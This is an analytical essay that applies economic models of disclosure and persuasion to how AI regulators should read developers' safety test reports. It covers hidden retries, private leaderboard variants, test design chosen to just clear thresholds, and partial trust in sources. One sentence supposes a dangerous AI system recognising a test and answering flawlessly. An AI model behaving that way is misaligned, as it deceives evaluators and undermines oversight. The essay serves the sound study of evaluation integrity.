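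A regulator who interprets silence too generously can encourage developers to withhold poor results. Suppose every developer has a safety score, and the regulator treats silence as a score of 40 instead of 0. Every developer scoring below 40 then has a reason to stay silent. If those developers' true average is 20, the regulator overestimates their systems by 20 points on average. Feedback could correct this habit, as it seems to have done in the laboratory, but a regulator gets feedback only if somebody later reveals the missing results.

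Hagenbach and Saucet investigated whether people are less sceptical when scepticism would lead them to a conclusion they dislike. They recruited 464 people, mostly students in Berlin, who first took an intelligence test of 15 pattern puzzles. Half then played ten rounds as senders and half as receivers, without feedback between rounds. In each round, the sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message that had to be true but could be vague, such as "1, 2 or 3". The receiver then guessed the number and earned more the closer the guess was.

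For some receivers, the number was their own rank on the intelligence test in a group of five, with 1 the best. For others, it was a meaningless rank. Some senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, and others when the receiver guessed low. Suppose a sender who wants a low guess sends "1, 2 or 3". A sceptical receiver should conclude that the number is 3, because the sender would have ruled out 3 if possible. If the number is the receiver's own rank, this conclusion is unwelcome. When the sender wants a high guess, the sceptical conclusion is the lowest number in the message, which is the best rank and therefore welcome.

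Receivers were significantly less sceptical when scepticism implied that they had done badly than when the rank meant nothing, but they weren't significantly more sceptical when it implied that they had done well. The worse the implied rank, the less often they accepted it. Confident people might simply have kept to their earlier view of themselves, but Hagenbach and Saucet found that confident receivers did not account for the effect.

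A regulator may also prefer one answer, for instance if it has approved an earlier version of the system or if its government wants to attract AI companies. A sceptical reading of a missing safety result would then be unwelcome. Students' feelings about their own intelligence are very different from the decisions of an agency with written procedures, so the size of any such effect in regulators is unknown. A regulator could protect itself with little effort by deciding in advance how it will treat a missing result.

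The wording of a disclosure also matters. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, studied vague disclosure using a game close to Milgrom's. According to Hagenbach and Saucet's summary, many but not all receivers drew the sceptical conclusion, and their ability to do so depended on the sender's language. Regulators therefore have reason to require exact scores in a fixed format, as the STREAM checklist does, instead of relying on readers to treat phrases such as "limited capability" sceptically.

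### Repeated attempts

A developer can also report a good result and leave out the bad ones. In the earlier example, where the developer submitted one pass from five attempts, the probability of danger fell only from 20% to 17.2%. A dangerous system fails all five attempts with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, so 166 of the 200 dangerous systems and nearly all 800 safe ones have a pass to report. The table shows how this probability of danger depends on the number of attempts.

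| Attempts | Dangerous systems with a pass to report | Safe systems with a pass to report | Probability of danger after a reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 66% | 99.9% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 83% | almost 100% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 97% | almost 100% | 19.5% |

A single hidden retry is enough to take the probability above 10%, the limit for general release.

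If the developer had reported all five attempts, five passes would have lowered the probability of danger to 0.1%, while one pass and four fails would have raised it to 99.5%. When the developer reports only "pass", the regulator can't tell these two records apart. Even to correct statistically for selection, the regulator would need to know the number of attempts.

These figures assume the attempts are independent. If a system fails because of a persistent flaw rather than chance, it will fail again on a retry, and the regulator loses less than the table suggests. But a developer can also change the prompts or the scoring between attempts, effectively choosing the test, which gives it a better chance of a good result than luck alone would.

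### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of this kind concerns how well users like a model rather than how safe it is. Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score and leaderboard rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site let companies test several private variants of a model and publish the score of only one.

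"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google in about 5,800 contests collected between January and March 2025. It reports none from academic laboratories. Variants on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

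To see how much a company could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance explains the whole gap between the identical copies, but the gap between the different versions may also reflect a real difference in quality.

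Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is true, but a company exploits that noise when it can keep the luckier score. Arena's objection to the estimated size of the effect is stronger. The paper reports gains of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20 variants, both from a simulation. Arena pointed out that such gains depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

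The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The scores of the identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Four times as many votes would halve that error. Luck therefore gives a real advantage at first, but the advantage shrinks with more data, provided the new data arrive after the company has made its choice.

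Arena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, which benefits everyone. This is reasonable when the company releases the model it tested, but Meta released a different version of Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version separately. A good score for the customised model was weak evidence about the one people could download.

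A company may also learn from private attempts how to do well on the test. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's further training from 0 to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 items and an automated judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

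Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither recommendation, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, published under its earlier name, LMArena, explicitly allows all companies to test several variants before release. Arena also promised a public list of models that no longer take part in contests.

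The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets a company withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena shares that model's results only with the company. But nobody can stop a test of a public model once it begins. If a company releases a model it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

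Collecting new votes corrects well for luck, and a regulator can do the same with new test runs. Suppose a developer has reported the best of five attempts, leaving the probability of danger at 17.2%. If the regulator orders one fresh, independent run and counts the result whether it passes or fails, a pass lowers the probability to 6.5%, which is low enough for general release. But the fresh run doesn't reveal how the abandoned variants behaved. If 26 of 27 versions of a system had behaved dangerously, a regulator would want to know that before trusting the 27th.

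### When several parties have evidence

Outside laboratories or competitors may reveal what a developer hides, but their presence doesn't necessarily change what the developer itself discloses. In a model by Kartik and colleagues, each party may have independent evidence, which it can withhold but not falsify. If disclosure and concealment are both free, a developer discloses the same evidence whether or not others are present, because it still wants its own message to leave the regulator with as favourable an impression as possible, whatever the others reveal.

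This changes if disclosure itself has a downside for the developer. In this example, the safety score is the percentage chance that a system is safe, and the developer again has a result half the time. If disclosing is as bad for the developer as a five-point drop in the regulator's estimate, the developer withholds scores below 46.5 instead of 41.4. After silence, the regulator's estimate is 41.5, so a developer with a score at the cutoff considers its system safer than the regulator does.

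An outside laboratory may also have tested the same system. By the theorem in Kartik and colleagues' earlier paper, each party expects good information to bring the other closer to its own view. The developer therefore expects the laboratory's evidence to correct part of the regulator's pessimism without any burden on itself, so it has less reason to disclose. If that evidence would close half the gap on average, the cutoff rises to 51.8, and the regulator gets less information from the developer.

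An additional source can help or hurt a regulator. Kartik and colleagues show that it can hurt even if the source's interests are opposed to the developer's. When disclosure is costly, making it cheaper or making one source more likely to have a result helps a regulator with only one source but can hurt a regulator with several. This complicates the case for a duty to test, because such a duty makes a developer more likely to have a result.

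The effect reverses when hiding a result is more burdensome than disclosing it. If concealment carries a five-point penalty, the developer in the example withholds only scores below 36.5. At that cutoff, the regulator is more optimistic after silence than the developer is, so the developer expects the laboratory's evidence to make the regulator less optimistic. This makes silence less attractive, and the cutoff falls to 31.8 if the evidence would again close half the gap. Each additional source then helps the regulator both through its own evidence and by leading the developer to reveal more. Kartik and colleagues give a real example of such a penalty from January 2015, when the US road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

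## Choosing the test and the story told about its result

A developer that must publish every result can often still choose the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this choice alone can win more favourable decisions, even from someone who knows exactly what the test can detect and why the other side chose it.

In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The law requires the prosecutor to report whatever an investigation finds, but the prosecutor decides what to investigate. The judge would convict nobody without an investigation and 30% of defendants after a perfect one. To get the most convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants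 are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

### A test that just clears the threshold

The developer in the running example has a similar opportunity. The regulator puts the probability of danger at 20% and allows general release at 10% or below. If the developer cares only about general release, its best test passes every safe system and 44.4% of dangerous ones.

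Of 1,000 systems, all 800 safe ones then pass. The regulator will accept one dangerous system for every nine safe ones, so about 89 of the 200 dangerous systems can pass too. A system that passes has exactly a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the developer gets general release 88.9% of the time. With a perfect test, it would get general release only 80% of the time.

| Test | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Chance of general release | Danger after a pass | Cost of mistakes |
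|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 0% | – | 800 |
| Developer's choice | 44.4% | 100% | 88.9% | 10% | 800 |
| The honest test used so far | 30% | 90% | 78% | 7.7% | 620 |
| Perfect test | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0 |

The last column counts 1 for each safe system denied general release and 9 for each dangerous system granted it. The 10% threshold comes from these weights. The developer's test catches 111 dangerous systems but leaves the regulator no better off than having no test, because the 89 it misses do as much harm as 800 needless delays. The judge likewise gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, deciding correctly 70% of the time with or without it.

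Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best test with a graph of the sender's payoff at each probability the receiver might hold. Here the developer's payoff is 1 up to a 10% probability of danger and 0 above it. A test splits the prior of 20% into posteriors that average 20%. If there are two posteriors, the developer's expected payoff is the height at 20% of the straight line joining their points on the graph. The best line runs from a payoff of 1 at 10% to a payoff of 0 at 100%, which gives an expected payoff of 8/9, or 88.9%. The line ends at 100% because only dangerous systems fail this test. Failing safe systems too would only reduce the developer's chance of approval.

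The best test can change if the developer also values limited release, which the regulator allows when the probability of danger is at most 30%. If limited release is worth more than seven-ninths as much as general release, the developer prefers a test with a good result, which leaves the probability of danger at 10%, and a fair result, which leaves it at 30%. Of every 1,000 systems, half get the good result (450 safe and 50 dangerous) and half get the fair result (350 safe and 150 dangerous), so the regulator never refuses a system outright.

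### What the developer and regulator have to know

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the developer and the regulator start with the same prior, and neither knows whether the system is dangerous. The regulator sees which test the developer chose, knows how often safe and dangerous systems pass it, and learns the true result. The developer can't change the test or falsify the result afterwards. Drug companies come close to meeting this last condition because they must submit a trial's design to the US Food and Drug Administration beforehand, and departing from it invalidates the trial.

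The developer can even withhold the result without changing the outcome, as long as the regulator knows which test it ran and the developer can't fake a pass, because the regulator can then treat silence as a fail. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can't commit to a test never gains more than one who can, so 88.9% is a ceiling when the regulator understands the developer's position.

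*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a sender who commissions a report from a body that it can sometimes influence. The receiver can't tell an honest report from an influenced one. In the running example, suppose the laboratory gives in to the developer 10% of the time and then reports a pass whether or not the system is dangerous. To keep the probability that a system is dangerous after a pass at 10%, the developer has to choose a stricter test, one that only 38.3% of dangerous systems would pass when the laboratory reports honestly. If the laboratory gave in more than 44.4% of the time, the developer could not get general release even with a perfect test.

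The least realistic assumption for AI evaluation is that the regulator knows the pass rates. Kaur noted that almost no laboratory reports how often its procedure detects a dangerous model. Suppose every safe system passes and 60% of dangerous ones do, but the regulator thinks only 30% of dangerous ones do. The regulator will estimate a 7% chance that a system that passed is dangerous and allow general release, although the correct figure is 13%. The developer then obtains general release 92% of the time, more than the ceiling. A regulator could learn the true rate by following released systems, but each company releases too few for this to work quickly.

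Developers also tend to test their systems privately first, so they may know more than the regulator when they choose the official test. A developer that knows its system is safe would prefer a test that can show it. So if a developer chooses a weak test when a better one is available at similar cost, the regulator should raise its estimate of the risk before it sees any result.

Some developers may want accurate results. A company has no reason to let dangerous systems pass if releasing one would harm it more than the release is worth. Differences in priors also matter, and Alonso and Câmara extend the model to parties that disagree from the start in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. A developer that puts the danger at 5% expects to win general release 97.2% of the time with the weak test and 95% with a perfect one. It has much less to gain from a weak test than a developer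 that shares the regulator's 20%.

Developers also lack full control over testing, because outside evaluators may examine the same system. Suppose the regulator will always follow the developer's test with the honest test from the table, and that the two tests err independently. The 44.4% test now serves the developer poorly. A pass leaves the danger at 10%, so a fail on the second test raises it to 43.8%, and only 74.7% of systems obtain general release. The developer does best with a test that only 6.3% of dangerous systems pass. A pass then lowers the danger to 1.6%, and a fail on the second test raises it only to 10%, so all the systems that pass the first test, 81.3% of the total, obtain general release. The number of dangerous systems released falls from 89 per 1,000 without the second test to 13 with it. The prospect of the second test leads the developer to choose a far stricter first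 test, even though the second result never changes a decision.

### When vagueness helps

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows, or thinks it knows, how to interpret a result. But a sender may benefit from leaving the result's meaning unclear.

In *Ambiguous Persuasion*, Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018) imagine a company that wants doctors to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic. The brand-name drug always works, while the generic may not. Without more information, the doctor would choose the generic. The company sponsors a study with two possible results and leaves open which one means the generic works. The doctor can then read either result as proof that the generic works or as proof that it doesn't. A doctor who considers both readings and judges each drug by its worst case will always prescribe the brand-name drug, which no study with a clear meaning could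 achieve.

The doctor's behaviour is strange, though, because the doctor preferred the generic before the study and abandons it whatever the result, even though nobody can interpret the study. *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2020) shows that the company's advantage depends on this change of mind. In its example, a politician wants a voter to support the status quo. Clear information can achieve this at most 75% of the time. Vague information achieves it every time if the voter updates as the doctor does, but the voter would have been better off always choosing the new policy, judged by the voter's own earlier views. If the voter instead keeps to the plan that looked best beforehand, and both sides judge by the worst case, the politician gains nothing by being vague.

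*A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) defends the original result by showing that the receiver acts consistently if their beliefs before the message have a "rectangular" form. But these beliefs may be very different from the initial beliefs Beauchêne and colleagues assumed.

This kind of vagueness pushes a decision-maker who judges each option by its worst case towards the one with the most predictable outcome. For an AI regulator, that is usually refusing release. The vagueness would therefore help a competitor who wants the system held back, but not a developer who wants it approved.

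Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, found that vagueness can help a sender even if the receiver follows the best plan. This requires the receiver to be averse to ambiguity, meaning they dislike not knowing the probabilities, and the sender not to be so averse to it that only the worst case matters.

Their introductory example can be read as a bank stress test. A supervisor publishes the result of a test on a bank that is equally likely to be weak or sound, and an investor then withdraws, holds or buys. Each cell gives the supervisor's payoff and then the investor's.

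| | Withdraw | Hold | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bank | −4, 2 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Sound bank | −4, −4 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The supervisor and the investor both want the investor to buy if the bank is sound. If the bank is weak, the investor would rather withdraw, but the supervisor wants the investor to hold. The investor withdraws when the probability that the bank is sound is below 20%, holds when it is between 20% and 50%, and buys when it is above 50%.

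If the supervisor used a perfectly accurate test, an investor advised to hold would know that the bank was weak and would withdraw. The best clear test recommends buying for three-quarters of sound banks and holding for all other banks. After a recommendation to hold, the bank has exactly a 20% chance of being sound, so the investor complies. The supervisor's average payoff is 1.25.

This test amounts to using an accurate version 75% of the time and an empty version, which always recommends holding, 25% of the time. If the investor follows the recommendations, both sides average 1.5 from the accurate version and 0.5 from the empty one. The supervisor could instead leave the choice of version to a process whose odds are unclear to everyone. An ambiguity-averse investor then acts as if the chance of the empty version were higher than their best estimate. The supervisor can therefore raise the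 chance of the accurate version above 75% and still have the investor follow the recommendations.

With one formula that Cheng and colleagues use, the chance can rise to 78%. The investor in effect divides each version's probability by the sum of its payoff and 5. That gives 0.78/6.5 = 0.12 for the accurate version and 0.22/5.5 = 0.04 for the empty one. The ratio is 3 to 1, so the investor acts as if the chance were still 75%. The supervisor's average payoff rises slightly, from 1.25 to 1.28, and the investor also gains.

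The method works only because both sides prefer the accurate version. If they ranked the versions differently, the investor's caution would work against the supervisor. The receiver also needs at least three possible actions. With only two, the receiver can make good use of extra information only by choosing the best action after every message, so the sender cannot do better than a clear test.

A developer therefore can't gain from this kind of vagueness if the regulator can only grant or refuse general release. Limited release adds a third option, and the developer that valued it at more than seven-ninths of general release chose a test that gave 350 safe systems only limited release. Both sides would prefer a version of the test that moved some of those 350 up to general release. A mixture of better and worse versions could then benefit the developer, provided the regulator is averse to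 ambiguity and the developer is not too averse to it, though the developer need not be less averse than the regulator.

Cheng and colleagues suggest several ways to create such ambiguity. A drug company can leave subcontractors some discretion over how they run a clinical trial. Bank supervisors can base stress tests on the banks' private models. Someone who relies on AI for recommendations can choose a neural network over a simpler statistical method. The network may be more accurate on average, but it is harder to know when an individual recommendation is reliable. People also make these choices for ordinary reasons, such as cost and expertise, so making them is not evidence of a strategy.

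An AI developer could similarly let an outside laboratory decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. But Cheng and colleagues show that the gain from ambiguity disappears if everyone understands that the sender knows in advance how the ambiguity will resolve. A developer familiar with the laboratory's usual methods would have that knowledge, so the theory probably explains little of the vagueness in AI reports. A simpler explanation is that vague reports hide weak methods from regulators who don't ask about them.

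### Explaining a result after it arrives

A developer can also wait for the results and then offer an explanation. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who can't change the data but can propose a way to interpret them. The receiver compares the proposed interpretation with their own and adopts whichever makes the data more likely.

Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor starts by treating every chance of success from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the entrepreneur's chance has stayed the same throughout, the investor should put the sixth company's chance of success at 57%. The entrepreneur argues that the chance changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter. If the investor accepts this, the estimate rises to 80%.

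The second story also fits better. The five outcomes had a probability of 1.7% if nothing changed and 8.3% if the chance of success changed after the second company. An investor who chooses the story that fits better will believe the entrepreneur even if nothing changed. The entrepreneur had the advantage of choosing the break after seeing the outcomes.

The same argument could mislead a regulator. Suppose a developer runs the honest test five times and reports two fails followed by three passes. Together, the results raise the probability of danger from 20% to 31.2%, too high even for limited release. The developer then says that a software fault made the first two runs fail. If the regulator accepts this and counts only the three passes, the probability drops to 0.9%, low enough for general release. The five results had a probability of 0.85% if all the runs were sound and 58.9% if the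 first two were certain to fail, so the developer's explanation fits the results 69 times better.

In the basic model, receivers don't discount a biased persuader's explanation, and they ignore the persuader's freedom to choose it after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider receivers who know the persuader is biased and so demand a better fit, and report that their main results keep the same general form. If receivers demanded a tenfold better fit, the investor would reject the entrepreneur's story, which fits only five times better, but the regulator would still accept the developer's.

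A regulator that fully allowed for the developer's motive would not treat its explanation as evidence of a software fault, because the developer would blame a fault whether or not there had been one. The regulator has to estimate how likely such a fault was before anyone saw the results. If the estimate is 1%, averaging over both readings puts the probability of danger at 18.7%, and the regulator should allow only limited release. If it is 5%, the probability of danger is 7.4% and general release is justified. Because the decision depends on how common such faults are, the regulator should look for direct evidence, such as the software's records from the first two runs.

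Some explanations of this kind are true. OpenAI blamed the software around its model for a low score on ARC-AGI-3, and supported the claim by rerunning the test with two settings changed. The rerun was much stronger evidence than the fact that the explanation fit the original score.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the better an explanation fits the data, the less it can move beliefs away from the prior. By Bayes' rule, if an explanation raises the probability of a claim, it can't make the data more likely than the old probability divided by the new one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous. If a critic wants to raise that to 90%, any explanation that does so can make the data at most 22% likely (0.2/0.9). A developer who wants to lower it to 1% has to raise the probability of safety from 80% to 99%, so its explanation can make the data up to 81%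 likely (0.8/0.99). A regulator that picks the explanation with the best fit will therefore tend to favour reassuring ones when it already thinks a system is probably safe.

Hearing from both sides doesn't solve this problem. An honest critic can lose because the true explanation often fits random-looking data worse than an invented one. Competing persuaders tend to offer explanations that fit the data too well, which leaves the regulator close to its prior even when the data should have moved it. More data can also help a persuader by giving them more points at which to claim that something changed. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that persuaders are more effective when they can give different people different explanations in private. Regulators in several countries could limit this by publishing and comparing the explanations they receive.

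This kind of persuasion probably describes AI developers better than the other two. Companies routinely interpret their own results, and they know more than regulators about what could have gone wrong in a test. They can also explain away an outsider's result, so they don't need to control every test. Repeated scrutiny makes this harder if regulators record each explanation and check whether the company applies it consistently to later models. A company that dismisses two early failures because of a software fault should also be willing to discard early passes from the same software.

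A regulator that asks a developer to interpret a test in advance should require one interpretation that covers every possible score, including scores that would count against release. Aina, in *Tailored Stories*, studies persuaders who don't know what the receiver will observe and can supply several interpretations beforehand. A developer might write that a low score on a biology test would show that its model lacks dangerous knowledge, and that a high score would show only that the test measures textbook facts. If the regulator accepts whichever reading matches the score, it will lower its estimate of the probability that the model has dangerous knowledge after a low score and leave it unchanged after a high one. Its average posterior across possible scores is then below its prior, which no single reading of the test could justify.

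## Updating on a source that is only partly trusted

A regulator that hears two accounts of how a result came about can give each a probability and average over them. This worked better than picking one account when the developer blamed a software fault for two failed runs. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, develop this approach into a general rule for someone who knows what a source claims about its test but isn't sure the claim is true.

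The regulator gives a probability τ, its trust weight, to the result having come from the test that the report describes. With probability 1 − τ, the result came from some other process. Write σ for the probability of the result under the stated test and ρ for its probability under the alternative, with a subscript D for dangerous systems and S for safe ones. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × [τσ_D + (1 − τ)ρ_D] / [τσ_S + (1 − τ)ρ_S]

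With τ = 1, this is the ordinary rule.

Suppose a developer says it ran the honest test, which 30% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones pass. The regulator sets τ, the probability that this claim is true, at 0.5, and suspects that if the claim is false, the developer would report a pass whatever happened. It should then expect a reported pass from 65% of dangerous systems (half of 30% plus half of 100%) and 95% of safe ones. A reported pass lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 14.6%, whereas under full trust it would fall to 7.7%, so the regulator can allow only limited release. General release would require a τ of at least 0.85.

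A developer that always reports a pass never reports a fail, so a fail must have come from the honest test, and it still raises the probability of danger to 63.6%. The regulator therefore discounts passes but not fails, which is a problem if the developer was honest all along. The regulator's estimate of the probability of danger would then average 25.4% instead of 20%, and for every 1,000 systems tested, it would deny general release to the 720 safe ones that passed.

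### Why a rare result arouses suspicion

Under the ordinary rule, only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. If 50% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones produce a result, it shifts beliefs exactly as much as a result that 5% and 1% produce. Noor and Yang call this homogeneity and argue that it amounts to complete trust in the source. In their example, someone who gets a text message asking for money worries about the sender if it is a relative, but suspects a scam if it is an acquaintance, who would hardly ever ask. This can happen even if a genuine request would be equally strong evidence of the sender's need in both cases.

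Noor and Yang's main theorem drops homogeneity and keeps the other conditions that characterise Bayesian updating. One of these is that a regulator who would refuse release under either of two possible tests should also refuse when it doesn't know which one the developer ran. Anyone who meets the remaining conditions must update by the formula, with the same τ and the same alternative process for all the tests under consideration. A regulator who distrusts the source therefore need not abandon Bayes' rule, but must consider more ways the result could have arisen. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not fully confident in the source.

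If a regulator is suspicious enough of a source, a good result can raise the regulator's estimate of danger. For example, an honest test might give a perfect score to 5% of safe systems and 1% of dangerous ones, while a shaped version gives it to 10% of safe systems and 60% of dangerous ones. If the regulator starts with a 20% probability of danger, a perfect score lowers it to 4.8% with full trust but raises it to 23.9% with τ = 0.9.

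An example with 10,000 systems, 2,000 of them dangerous, shows why. Honest tests give perfect scores to 360 safe systems and 18 dangerous ones. The other tenth of the tests are shaped, and they give perfect scores to another 80 safe systems and 120 dangerous ones. Of the 578 systems with a perfect score, 138 are dangerous.

The rarer the score is under the honest test, the larger the share of its occurrences that come from shaped tests. The next table keeps τ at 0.9 and leaves the shaped test unchanged. In every row, safe systems are five times as likely as dangerous ones to get the score under the honest test, so a fully trusting regulator would arrive at 4.8% each time.

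| Safe and dangerous systems with this score under the honest test | Probability of danger | Trust weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 7.5% | 0.95 |
| 5% and 1% | 23.9% | 0.65 |
| 0.5% and 0.1% | 51.2% | 0.16 |

The last column comes from applying Bayes' rule a second time, to the regulator's trust in the source. Trust rises if, under the regulator's prior, the result was more likely from the stated test than from the alternative, and falls if the result was less likely. The regulator then averages the two posteriors it would hold if it knew which process had produced the score (here 4.8% and 60%), weighting them by this revised trust.

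In the perfect-score example, the direction of the update changes at a trust weight (τ) of about 0.926. A regulator with a τ of 0.95 would lower its estimate to 15.8%, while one with a τ of 0.90 would raise it to 23.9%. Two agencies could therefore agree on the prior, the test and the likely form of cheating, and still disagree about whether a perfect score is reassuring. Noor and Yang use the term "backfire" for an update in the opposite direction to the one that full trust would require.

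### When a good result should count against a system

The reversal depends on assuming that shaping produces perfect scores six times as often for dangerous systems as for safe ones. This could be true if developers know roughly how safe their systems are. A company whose system would fail has a strong reason to train it on the test questions, while a company with a safe system may not bother. It could also be true if a dangerous system recognises the test and answers flawlessly, while a safe one makes a few ordinary mistakes.

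The assumption is often implausible. A developer that doesn't know whether its system is dangerous can't shape the results more when it is. Hidden retries don't have the required effect either. If the developer takes the honest test five times and reports the best score, 22.6% of safe systems and 4.9% of dangerous ones will get a perfect score. A regulator that sees a perfect score should therefore lower its estimate that the system is dangerous to 5.1%, even if it is certain that the developer retried.

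If shaping helps safe and dangerous systems equally, it can weaken a perfect score as evidence of safety but never turn it into evidence of danger. With 60% of both getting perfect scores from the shaped test and τ at 0.9, the estimate falls to 14.1%. Noor and Yang prove the general result that an alternative process that reveals nothing about the truth always pulls the posterior towards the prior, and never past it. A regulator therefore needs some evidence that the suspected form of shaping favours dangerous systems before it can count a good score against a developer. General unease about the developer justifies only a smaller fall in the estimate.

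A long run of good results can be suspicious even without that assumption. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assumed that in a few badly run line-ups, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. If one in 100 is badly run, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%.

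The same happens with repeated passes. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer ran the honest test every time, and a 10% chance that it reported a pass every time regardless.

| Passes reported, with no fails | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% |
| 4 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 20 | 10.7% |
| 30 | 15.3% |

Four passes justify general release but twenty don't, because a run that long starts to suggest that the developer never reports a fail. Even a safe system has only a 12% chance of passing the honest test twenty times in a row. The estimated probability that the system is unsafe therefore rises back towards its starting value of 20%, but it can't exceed that, because reports from such a developer carry no information about the system. Gunn and colleagues note that this changes if the hidden failure is more common with unsafe systems than with safe ones,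 or the reverse, since evidence of the failure is then also evidence about whether the system is safe.

Nineteen passes and one fail would be far more reassuring than twenty passes. The fail would show that the developer had run the honest test, and the nineteen passes would make it almost impossible that the system was dangerous. A developer that understood this would invent a fail, but the strategic sender in Noor and Yang's example doesn't, because it aims to influence only people who take its reports at face value. A regulator that published its reasoning should expect the alternative process to change in response.

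The calculation also assumes that the developer is honest in all the runs or in none. If it decided separately for each run whether to be honest, further passes would keep lowering the estimate. The regulator can often find out which assumption is closer to the truth, for instance by asking whether the same people and software produced every run.

### Confirmation bias and a source's record

Limited trust can make a regulator's existing opinion reinforce itself. Suppose two regulators both put τ at 0.5 and suspect that the alternative to the honest test is worthless because any system has a 50% chance of passing it. One initially thinks the system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the other thinks it has an 80% chance.

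| Prior probability of danger | After a pass | After a fail | Trust weight after a pass | Trust weight after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 69.6% | 88.9% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Each regulator trusts the source more when the result agrees with its prior. Both still move in the right direction after either result, but by the wrong amounts. If the test was honest all along and each prior is correct, the optimistic regulator's estimate will average 17.1% and the worried regulator's 80.8%, so each moves, on average, towards the view it already favoured.

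Both regulators are reasoning soundly. Under its own beliefs about the source, each one's average posterior equals its prior, as it should. The drift occurs because the source is better than they think. Noor and Yang show that this pattern appears whenever the stated test is more accurate than the suspected alternative for both safe and dangerous systems. If the alternative is more accurate, the average moves towards the middle instead. The degree of trust affects only the size of the drift.

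Limited trust doesn't explain everything called confirmation bias. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence, and both groups became more convinced. Two regulators with the same τ and the same alternative can't diverge this way, because a pass and a fail together have the same likelihood ratio for both. They can diverge only if they suspect different things, as when an optimist thinks a dishonest evaluator would exaggerate risks and a pessimist thinks it would hide them.

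An evaluator that wants the regulator to hire it again could exploit the regulator's tendency to trust results that match its beliefs. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models news firms that slant their reports towards their customers' existing beliefs to seem reliable. The firms slant less when customers receive independent evidence of the truth. By the same reasoning, a regulator that later learns which systems were dangerous can judge an evaluator by its accuracy instead of by its agreement with the regulator.

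Whether correct results raise a regulator's trust depends on what the regulator suspects. If a regulator with τ at 0.5 suspects that the developer always reports a pass, one pass for a system that proved dangerous lowers τ to 0.23, and three lower it to below 0.03. Five passes for systems that proved safe also lower τ, from 0.5 to 0.37, because a developer that always reports a pass was certain to produce them. Only a reported fail raises τ, and a single one raises it to 1. If the regulator instead suspects that the test is worthless and has a 50% pass rate, the same five correct passes raise τ from 0.5 to 0.95.

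A record is weaker evidence than these figures imply, because a company may report honestly on minor models and behave differently when a major release is at stake. Noor and Yang point out that their model holds τ and ρ fixed while the stated test varies. But a regulator might reasonably trust a developer less because of the test it chose to describe, and a strategic developer might cheat differently on different tests. The figures are therefore safest for comparing similar tests from the same source. Using them also requires the regulator to name an alternative process and give it a probability, which it can't always justify.

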